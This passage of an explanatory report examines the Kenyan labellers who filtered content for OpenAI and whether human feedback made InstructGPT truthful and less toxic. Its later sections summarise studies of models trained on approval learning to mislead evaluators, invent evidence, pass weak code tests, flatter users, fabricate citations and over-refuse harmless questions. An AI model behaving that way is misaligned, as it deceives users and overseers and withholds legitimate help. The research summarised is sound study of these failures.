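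Workers took home 11 to 16 percent of Sama's $12.50 rate. The rest had to cover taxes, offices and supervisors, so Sama did not keep all of it, though people often quote the rate as if it did. The profit cannot be calculated without a breakdown of these costs.

The two accounts differ much more on workload. Over nine hours without a break, a labeller would have just over two minutes per passage to get through 250, or nearly eight to get through 70. Perrigo reports that passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes to read, so a labeller could finish 250 only if most were short.

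The value of the contracts allows a rough check on how many passages workers labelled per shift. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in total, which at $12.50 an hour would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. In that time, labellers would have got through about 93,000 passages at Sama's figure of 70 a shift, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at the workers' figure of 150 to 250. Perrigo reports that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. However, several people may have labelled the same passage, and the workers were describing what Sama expected of them, which may have been more than they managed.

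### Counselling and psychological harm

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about sexual abuse. The workers were entitled to see counsellors, but they said sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama said it was "incorrect" that employees had access only to group sessions.

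This conflict may arise partly because employees can't always use what a company offers. Therapists may have been available at any time, even if workers felt they couldn't leave their desks to see them. Even a small commission for speed would have added to that feeling.

Interviews with four of about three dozen labellers can't show how common the harm was, and those most upset by the work may have been the most willing to talk to a journalist. A stronger study would assess labellers before they started and again some months later, and compare them with colleagues at the same firm who labelled harmless material. That would help separate the effects of reading the passages from the effects of low pay, long shifts or problems that began before the job.

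OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content. OpenAI called this its "previous understanding", which suggests that it had relied on what Sama told it and had not checked conditions itself.

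### Why did the contracts end early?

The three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, were due to run until November 2022, but Sama decided in February to end them. It blamed the dispute over illegal images in the separate pilot project. Sama said its employees in East Africa raised concerns "right away" and that it later dismissed the people who had failed to vet the request properly.

Four employees said their managers gave them a different reason for ending the OpenAI work. On 14 February, TIME published an investigation into Sama's work for Facebook, in which moderators watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. In response, another client, a subsidiary of the airline Lufthansa, wanted Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and then stopped using the company. On 17 February, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior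 colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work".

These dates fit the employees' account, but they don't rule out Sama's, because the image pilot took place in the same month. Both could be true, since a company that had just received damaging publicity about disturbing content would have had an extra reason to drop a client that was asking for more work with such content.

In late February Sama's human resources staff told the labellers that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. The workers had complained about the conditions, but one recalled replying that "it was a way to provide for our families". Sama moved most of the team to lower-paying projects without the explicit-content bonus, and the others lost their jobs. For a junior labeller, the bonus had been 29 percent of regular monthly pay before tax and commission.

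### Why were the InstructGPT contractors happier?

Most of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were satisfied with their pay. Their satisfaction is not evidence against the Kenyan workers' complaints, because the contractors had a different job, in which only some of the material was disturbing.

The survey doesn't show what all the InstructGPT contractors thought either, since only about half of them answered it. Contractors who disliked the pay might also have left before OpenAI ran the survey. Respondents lived in countries with very different wages, so the same rate could have seemed generous to one person and poor to another.

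The TIME interviews have a similar weakness, since Perrigo spoke to only about one in nine of the people on the project. But he could check what they told him about pay against documents, whereas a satisfaction survey records only how people felt about their pay.

### Sama after OpenAI

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation and all work on language by March, and focus on labelling images and video for computer vision. It chose not to renew a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, so about 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs.

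Former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament that year to investigate their treatment. Kenyan workers have also formed the Data Labelers Association, whose potential membership is large. A reporter for the technology site 404 Media found on a visit to Kenya that nearly everyone he spoke to had worked as a labeller or content moderator, or knew somebody who had.

Most of the lawsuits against Sama, however, come from its content moderation work for Meta, Facebook's parent company, which involved deciding whether to remove users' posts. The moderators and OpenAI's labellers, who supplied training examples for software, had the same employer and made similar complaints, but a ruling on the moderators' treatment would not establish what happened on the OpenAI project.

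Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, accused Sama and Meta of misrepresenting the job and neglecting moderators' mental health. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya. The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. The decision allowed the case against Meta to continue but did not settle whether Motaung's accusations were true.

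Another group of moderators sued after Sama left the business. Axios' *Sama's wins and losses training AI in Africa* (2023) counts 184 of them and reports that the case went to mediation that August. Mediation evidently didn't end the dispute, because the Associated Press described the case as ongoing in April 2026, with the moderators seeking $1.6 billion. Thirty former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

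The moderators' cases include larger claims of psychological harm than the interviews with OpenAI's labellers do. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) refers to a 2024 lawsuit that alleged severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 people who had moderated content for Meta. Some of them may also be among the 184. These claims can't be used to estimate how many of OpenAI's labellers became ill, because they are allegations and concern people who watched videos as well as reading text.

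In 2023 Sama also requested an assessment from Fairwork, a research project that sets minimum standards for working conditions. Fairwork (2025) is a follow-up to that assessment. For the original, researchers interviewed workers and managers at three sites in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. Sama was due to have left language work and moderation by then, so the researchers came too late to see the OpenAI project.

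In late 2023 Gonzalez told Axios that Sama had more than 3,000 people and wanted to reach 10,000. It still labelled data for Meta, including recordings from Ray-Ban smart glasses. Workers said they had seen people's bank cards, and people undressed, using the bathroom or having sex. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was investigating. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists this case separately from the labelling of text for OpenAI.

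Meta paused the glasses work and then ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April 2026, Sama gave notice that it would make 1,108 employees in Nairobi redundant. It said that it had tried to persuade Meta to reconsider and that such changes were normal in the industry. HapaKenya speculates that Meta may have wanted to distance itself from the place where its contractors had viewed the recordings. The contract Meta ended was for work such as data labelling. Some reports described the redundant workers as content moderators, but Sama had stopped moderating for Meta three years earlier.

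Sama said that its employees had received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* quotes Grace, a worker interviewed after the redundancies, as saying that "the only thing that they offered us was wellness", meaning access to counsellors. She was describing what Sama offered people who had lost their jobs, whereas OpenAI's labellers had complained four years earlier that they struggled to get counselling while doing the work.

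*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Sama had told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and liquidating its assets. The company blamed lawsuits, but it had also lost a major contract with Meta seven months earlier, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Labelling in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has changed suppliers since it made InstructGPT. It began phasing out its work with Scale AI in 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Meta had just agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale and had hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' plans through Scale, which prepared their data. Instructions to labellers can reveal which abilities a developer is trying to improve.

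OpenAI still uses people to judge and improve its models' answers. An article on the French site Developpez.com, *Des prestataires chargés de former l'IA d'OpenAI ont été licenciés*, describes contractors who read real users' requests to make ChatGPT's replies sound more human. OpenAI reportedly dismissed some of them for using AI to do the work. When a contractor has a chatbot judge an answer, the chatbot's judgment is recorded as a person's, and the next model may learn the patterns that OpenAI was paying people to correct.

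Much of the better-paid work now goes to specialists. A cardiologist might invent a difficult case, check a model's report on it, and rank several of the model's answers. The InstructGPT contractors did similar work, but OpenAI generally told them to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked.

Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale University, compared rates advertised by Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises his findings:

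| Work advertised on Outlier | Maximum hourly rate |
|---|---|
| Doctors in the United States | $180 |
| Swahili in Tanzania | $12.50 |
| Tagalog in the Philippines | $7.50 |

The top rate is 24 times the lowest, but these are advertised maximums and don't show what people typically earn. The Tanzanian rate equals what OpenAI paid Sama for an hour of work in Kenya. Outlier's rate goes to the worker rather than to a company, but a platform worker's income can stop when the tasks do, whereas Sama's labellers had a monthly salary.

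Posada spent six years interviewing platform workers, most in Venezuela. One, a former computing teacher called Rogelio, earned just over $2 on his first day of labelling images. In December 2020, he and his 13-year-old son made $20 in a day by marking objects in pictures of people's homes. The task disappeared in early 2021, and his earnings fell below the $5 a week that one platform, Hive, required before paying workers.

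He had also worked for Remotasks, another platform for such tasks. When it closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, Scale AI said it had given workers three weeks' notice. Scale AI later admitted that the notices had never reached the Kenyan workers, which it blamed on operational errors.

Posada argues that qualifications raise the advertised rate without giving workers more control. Outlier's terms allow it to delay payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. He found the same wording in the Remotasks terms from 2021. He also cites reporting by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 platform workers. Nearly all said the companies had, over time, demanded more, allowed less time for each task and paid less. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and days later the same work reappeared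 under another name at $16.

Some workers have sued in the United States. In a California case, Scale AI, one of its subsidiaries, a recruitment firm called HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. Lawyers could receive up to about $4.2 million, which would leave roughly $8.3 million before other costs. The judge had given the settlement preliminary approval but had not made a final decision by 17 November 2026.

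A lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor, which says it has more than 30,000 experts, wrongly classified lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors, although it set their rates, controlled their hours and monitored their screens. The lawsuit also accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying the workers. The classification matters because employees in the United States, unlike independent contractors, generally have a legal right to a minimum wage and overtime pay.

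### Who owes the labellers what?

Companies that outsource this work often defend it by saying that workers' alternatives are worse. Sama said it had lifted 65,000 people out of poverty since 2008, and its OpenAI labellers objected when it took the work away. Their objection is good evidence that they preferred the job to their other options, but it doesn't show that the pay was fair or that Sama and OpenAI had done enough to limit the harm. People with few alternatives may accept bad conditions, and they can want to keep a job and also want it to improve. Promotion was also uncommon. According to Axios, only about 10 percent of Sama's workers moved from entry-level roles into product or management roles.

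It is harder to settle which company should have paid for better conditions. OpenAI said that wages and counselling were Sama's responsibility, and Sama did control the shifts, the commission and the therapists. But OpenAI chose the passages, and it could have sent shorter ones, or required a daily exposure limit in the contract and checked that Sama kept to it. It therefore seems reasonable to hold Sama responsible for how it managed the workers, and OpenAI for what it asked them to read and for the safeguards it assumed were in place.

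Cost was probably not the main obstacle to higher pay. If the $150,000 paid for 12,000 hours of labelling, doubling the workers' take-home pay would have cost between $16,000 and $24,000, plus tax. By January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion. But higher wages would not have made the passages less disturbing, and a larger bonus might have encouraged people to continue after the work began to harm them.

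OpenAI could also have known about problems in the data-labelling industry. It belongs to the Partnership on AI, a coalition that has drawn attention to a growing body of research on the "precarious working conditions" of people who label data. Fairwork argues that, without global standards, companies will keep the returns from AI while workers bear the risks. Binding standards would also make it harder for clients to save money by choosing suppliers that spend less on staff.

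Sama's liquidation makes the Facebook moderators' claims against Meta more important, because even if they win against Sama, a company that is selling its assets to pay creditors may have little left for them. The Court of Appeal's 2024 ruling means that Meta has to answer the moderators in a Kenyan court. The Oversight Lab, which campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, argues that outsourcing leaves workers pursuing a contractor while the client benefits from their labour. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, reports that the organisation wants compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

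## Did human feedback make the models more truthful?

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on both of OpenAI's main tests, but those tests covered mistakes that labellers can recognise fairly easily. People can check a summary against the article it came from, and many know that a popular myth is false. They are much worse at spotting a made-up date or reference, and later experiments suggest that training a model on people's approval can make its errors harder to notice.

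### Fewer invented details

A language model hallucinates when it presents invented information as fact. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on closed-domain tasks, in which the answer should use only the text that the user supplies. Labellers found invented information in 41 percent of GPT-3's outputs and 21 percent of InstructGPT's. The figures combine models of all three sizes.

This is a large improvement, though about one InstructGPT output in five still contained something made up. The result is also narrow, because outputs were checked against a supplied text rather than for factual accuracy. A fact added to a summary from outside the article counts as a hallucination even if it is correct, but a mistake repeated from the article does not. Summaries and questions about a supplied text accounted for only 6.8 percent of the customer prompts in the comparison data, compared with 12.4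 percent for open questions, which have no supplied text to check against.

### Fewer popular misconceptions

For open questions, OpenAI used TruthfulQA, which has 817 short questions such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. A model could avoid every falsehood by never answering, so researchers also count the answers that are both truthful and informative.

In their introduction, Ouyang and colleagues say InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In their results section, they call the improvements in human ratings "small but significant". Automatic scoring, by models trained for the purpose, showed an even larger gain than the introduction claims. For the largest model, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25 to 69 percent. All three accounts show an improvement, but it would be unwise to quote any one figure as its size.

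The automatic scores are still useful for comparing the stages of training. The table gives them for the models with 175 billion parameters. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 3.3% |
| After demonstrations | 51.5% | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| After reinforcement learning alone | 75.5% | 75.2% | 0.3% |
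| InstructGPT (original training text mixed in) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

Training on demonstrations nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all the extra ones were uninformative. The model had mostly learned to avoid falsehoods by saying very little. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose substantially only after reinforcement learning on the labellers' rankings. This is the best evidence in the InstructGPT paper that rankings improved truthfulness, even though labellers had put helpfulness first.

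The smallest model was an exception. In the human ratings, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The automatic scores suggest that one reason was OpenAI's decision to mix GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The small model gave truthful and informative answers 52 percent of the time without that text, but only 29 percent with it. The extra text seems to have preserved some of GPT-3's misconceptions along with its skills. Adding it lowered the largest model's score by only about six points.

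The test's designers had chosen some questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, which arguably made the test unfair to GPT-3. When Ouyang and colleagues left those questions out, InstructGPT's advantage shrank by only a couple of percentage points.

The wording of the prompt made more difference. OpenAI also tried a prompt that told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone then gave truthful answers 94 percent of the time, but only 59 percent of its answers were also informative. With the same prompt, the final InstructGPT's truthful answers fell from 71 to 61 percent, and only 32 percent were both truthful and informative. Although fairly truthful by default, it evidently didn't always decline questions when it should have.

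### Why approval differs from truth

Labellers can't check every claim, and a small example shows how a false answer can win.

Suppose a user asks when a town's bridge opened, and the correct year is 1928. One output says that it opened in 1931. Another says that the exact year is uncertain but was probably in the late 1920s. Imagine that 20 percent of labellers look up the date, and 95 percent of them prefer the cautious answer. The other 80 percent go by how the answers read, and 70 percent of them prefer the definite one. The false answer then wins 57 percent of the time:

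0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.57

A reward model that learned these preferences accurately would score the false answer higher by log(0.57 / 0.43) = 0.28. Reinforcement learning would then make similar answers more common.

Labellers don't need to check everything to prevent this. With these numbers, the cautious answer would win if about 31 percent of labellers looked up the date. But if 90 percent of those who didn't check preferred the definite answer, 47 percent of labellers would have to look it up.

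OpenAI's instruction to reward humility should have made the definite answer less appealing, but its instruction to put helpfulness first would have favoured that answer, because an exact year looks more helpful than a vague answer.

Demonstrations create a different problem, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has already learned, which the labeller can't see. Suppose a labeller looks up a minor novelist's birthday and writes it as the answer. If the date was missing from the model's original training text, the model can't connect it with anything it has already learned. It may memorise this one date, but it may also learn a general habit of answering such questions with a specific date. A labeller who writes "I don't know" can cause the opposite error, by training the model to withhold a fact it has learned.

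Some experimental evidence supports this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

Comparisons are better suited to teaching a model when to answer, because labellers judge what the model itself has written. If labellers rank correct answers above "I don't know" and wrong guesses below it, the model does best by guessing only when it is likely to be right. But this depends on labellers noticing which guesses are wrong.

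### Raters trust confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well people notice errors. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes. Another group rated the overall quality of each text from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

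Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training on such ratings would therefore teach a model more about answering than about being correct.

The researchers also showed workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of an answer and let it influence how they judge particular errors.

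In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Workers judged 1,500 of the answers, and the researchers checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. This was partly because cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

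Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they rose together perfectly. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. The experiment with hidden instructions is stronger evidence, but the researchers estimated the true error rates themselves, knowing what they were testing. The workers were also less closely supervised than OpenAI's labellers.

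People can also misjudge accuracy in the other direction. In an experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants gave feedback to a system that located faces in photographs. They thought it became less accurate during the task, although its accuracy never changed. Those who gave interactive feedback, rather than just yes-or-no judgments, perceived a bigger decline. However, a misplaced box around a face is obvious, unlike a false date in a text.

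### Learning to persuade

If raters approve of some wrong answers, a model trained on their approval might get better at producing those answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks where they knew the correct answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They gave 35 people from Upwork three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. In the second task, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge whether each program worked. The evaluators didn't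 know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

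The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. In one case, evaluators were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. The reading models had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write, but still failed more demanding ones.

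Training made misleading arguments more likely when they earned a higher reward. Nobody had designed the training to produce deception, and the results can be explained without assuming that the models intended to deceive.

However, a typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the reward for programming came from two simple software tests instead of human ratings. The experiment shows what can happen when people can't check an answer properly, but it didn't measure how often ChatGPT misleads its users.

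### Telling people what they want to hear

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the person judging it, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, it might praise a faulty argument because the user seems proud of it. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites this finding to explain how human feedback can contribute to hallucination. However, Wen and colleagues point out that when Sharma's team tested whether a model could mislead people, they explicitly told it to deceive them. That test shows that a model can deceive people when told to, but not that ordinary training teaches it to do so.

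The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a clearer case of sycophancy in a finished product. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

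OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence that memory did so in general.

ChatGPT's users, who had no labelling instructions, gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that probably contributed to the problem. A paid labeller usually judges an answer to somebody else's question and gains nothing from being flattered by it. A user who has described a plan to leave a job may reasonably click thumbs-up on an encouraging reply, and may not find out for months whether the advice was good. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that is harder to measure and still depends on users' approval.

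OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no specific test for it before release. It had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with honesty or personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when users' ratings looked good.

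### Inventing references

Raters are likely to miss errors such as made-up references, which look real until somebody searches for them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied openly available models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters, comparing base models with versions that had received further training, including fine-tuning on demonstrations and training on preferences. The models answered 900 questions about American case law, scientific research and medicine. Some of the questions had no correct reference to give.

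The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent in the base models and 56.7 percent in the further-trained ones. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models, but not in the three original base models. The effect of asking was 47.8 percentage points larger in the further-trained models, or 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

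Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, without data on which citations were real. It scored the further-trained models' answers higher 86 percent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counted references without looking them up might make the same choice.

This fits the idea that human feedback rewards answers that look well supported, but Naboulsi doesn't claim to have proved it. The trained models may instead have been following instructions, since a model that supplies what people ask for will also invent references when it has none. He had predicted that training would increase fabrication most under the conditions that most encouraged it, but it didn't. To establish the cause, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards. His automatic judge also sometimes failed to find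 real publications, which would make some of the fabrication rates too high.

In InstructGPT, by contrast, feedback halved the rate of invented details. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI's labellers had the source text in front of them, whereas checking a legal citation means searching for the case. We can't be sure, because the models and training methods also differed.

### Why does guessing pay?

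Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models would state falsehoods even if confidence never fooled raters. Their explanation begins with the base model, which can avoid errors only if it can, in effect, tell valid statements from invalid ones. For some facts, the training text gives it too little evidence to do this.

They make this precise by imagining a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors chosen at random. The model counts a statement as valid if it assigns it more than a certain probability. The share of errors in the text that the model generates then satisfies

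error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies, and V and E are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies in the training text, and is normally small for a base model. Suppose all the statements are about people's birthdays. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so V/E is tiny. If the model misclassifies 30 percent of the test statements, at least about 60 percent of the birthdays it generates will be wrong.

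Facts that appear only once in the training text are especially hard for a model to get right. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Spelling is much easier because it follows patterns, which is why a model can write fluently and still invent a date.

Further training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" never does. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details.

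They propose telling models in advance that a wrong answer will cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen level of confidence, and that "I don't know" scores 0. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure.

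OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Overall, o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly, but only 24 percent of the answers it gives are right, compared with 46 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a one-point penalty for each mistake, they would score −51 and −4 per 100 questions, respectively. Both are small models from 2025, so the table doesn't show how often OpenAI's current models hallucinate. It also covers only isolated questions. *HalluHard* (2026) introduces a harder test based on multi-turn conversations.

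The same reasoning applies to human rankings, although Kalai and colleagues concentrate on tests. Suppose labellers prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90 percent of the time, but prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer only 60 percent of the time because they miss many errors. If "I don't know" has a reward of 0, the formula OpenAI used for InstructGPT's reward model would score a correct answer at about 2.20 and a wrong one at about −0.41. Guessing would then have a higher expected reward than "I don't know" whenever the model is more than 16 percent likely to be right. If labellers noticed enough errors to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 90 percent of the time, the threshold for guessing would be 50 percent.

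*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that rewarding confident, wordy answers encourages detailed fabrications. Vempala (2025), one of Kalai's co-authors, goes further in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. He argues that training after the base model stage destroys calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

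The argument that tests reward guessing is convincing as an account of incentives, but how much of the problem those incentives cause is less certain. Naboulsi notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing without measuring them separately. A test score can affect a model only if developers train for it or use it to choose between versions. Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than o4-mini. They may have another reason to encourage guessing, since a chatbot that declined to answer half of customers' questions could annoy them.

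Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Xu and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. OpenAI says it isn't inevitable because a model can decline to answer. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Xu's team counts any mismatch between a model's output and the correct one as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know", whereas OpenAI counts only confident falsehoods. A model that never answered would never hallucinate by OpenAI's definition, but it would be useless, so developers have to decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid a wrong one.

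### Which gains came from human feedback?

The strongest evidence for human feedback is still the comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, because the two had the same design and original training. Larger versions of GPT-3 were not clearly more truthful than smaller ones, but after training with feedback, larger models did much better. On the automatic scores, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers 29 percent of the time at 1.3 billion parameters, 46 percent at 6 billion and 69 percent at 175 billion. One possible explanation is that the larger models already contained more correct information and feedback made them more likely to use it.

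Kalai and colleagues agree that this kind of training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These are relatively easy to correct because many labellers know the truth and the training text often contains the correct answer alongside the myth. A rarely mentioned birthday is harder to get right, because labellers are less likely to know it and the training text is less likely to contain it.

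The cause of later models' improvement is much less clear. Naboulsi cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55 percent of the references that GPT-3.5 gave in answer to academic queries were fabricated, compared with 18 percent for GPT-4. But GPT-4 was a new model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback. In a later comparison, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini answered almost the same share of questions correctly, and gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer mistakes mainly because it declined more questions. Either human feedback or automatic rewards could have taught it to do this, and OpenAI doesn't say in its post which it used.

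Some improvements clearly come from reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spelled out the word and reliably counted one. But a model can't work out someone's birthday by reasoning if it never learned the date.

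Search can make models more truthful, and Ouyang and colleagues suggested combining their method with WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that let a model search the web. Other studies have found that search reduces hallucinations, but it doesn't eliminate them. According to a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that Naboulsi cites, commercial legal research tools still hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, even though they searched a database of cases before answering. Such a tool may retrieve the wrong case or none at all, and it must then either guess or report that it has no answer, like a model without search.

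## Did it stop toxic and inappropriate output?

Human feedback made InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful text. When the prompt asked for abusive text, InstructGPT wrote more of it than GPT-3. OpenAI later trained its models to refuse harmful requests, which reduced harmful answers but also made the models refuse harmless questions. To correct this, the company now relies less on labellers' rankings and more on written rules that another model applies.

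### Finishing an offensive sentence

Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentence openings, some of them offensive, for a model to continue. Perspective, Google's comment-moderation tool, automatically scored each continuation. Labellers also rated the continuations that three 175-billion-parameter models (GPT-3, the supervised model and InstructGPT) wrote for 1,729 openings. They judged how toxic each continuation was, both in itself and compared with what a reader would expect from the opening, as well as how well it followed from the opening and how much they liked it overall.

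The result depended on what else the prompt told the model to do.

| Instruction in the prompt | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be respectful | About 25 percent fewer toxic outputs |
| None | About the same |
| Be toxic | Much more toxic |

The labellers' ratings agreed with the automatic scores on the first two rows. The researchers chose more highly toxic openings than the standard test uses. That makes the models look more toxic than they normally would, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between them.

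The supervised model was the least toxic of the three, but its text also followed least well from the openings, and labellers liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken continuations. This model had also avoided falsehoods on TruthfulQA mostly by saying very little.

Most of this pattern arose because labellers prioritised helpfulness in training. They rewarded the model for doing what the user asked, and a user could ask for abuse as well as for respectful text. When a prompt asked for neither, training had done little to make the model continue an offensive opening more politely. Ouyang and colleagues call this obedience perhaps the greatest limitation of their models, though they note that toxic text has legitimate uses, such as training a content detector.

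The test is also rather unlike ordinary use. On customers' prompts, labellers flagged sexual content, violent content and insults to protected groups too rarely to show a significant difference between the models. They found InstructGPT's outputs more suitable for a customer assistant, but that judgment can depend on tone and relevance as much as on offensiveness. InstructGPT still sometimes produced sexual or violent text that nobody had asked for.

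### A null result on bias

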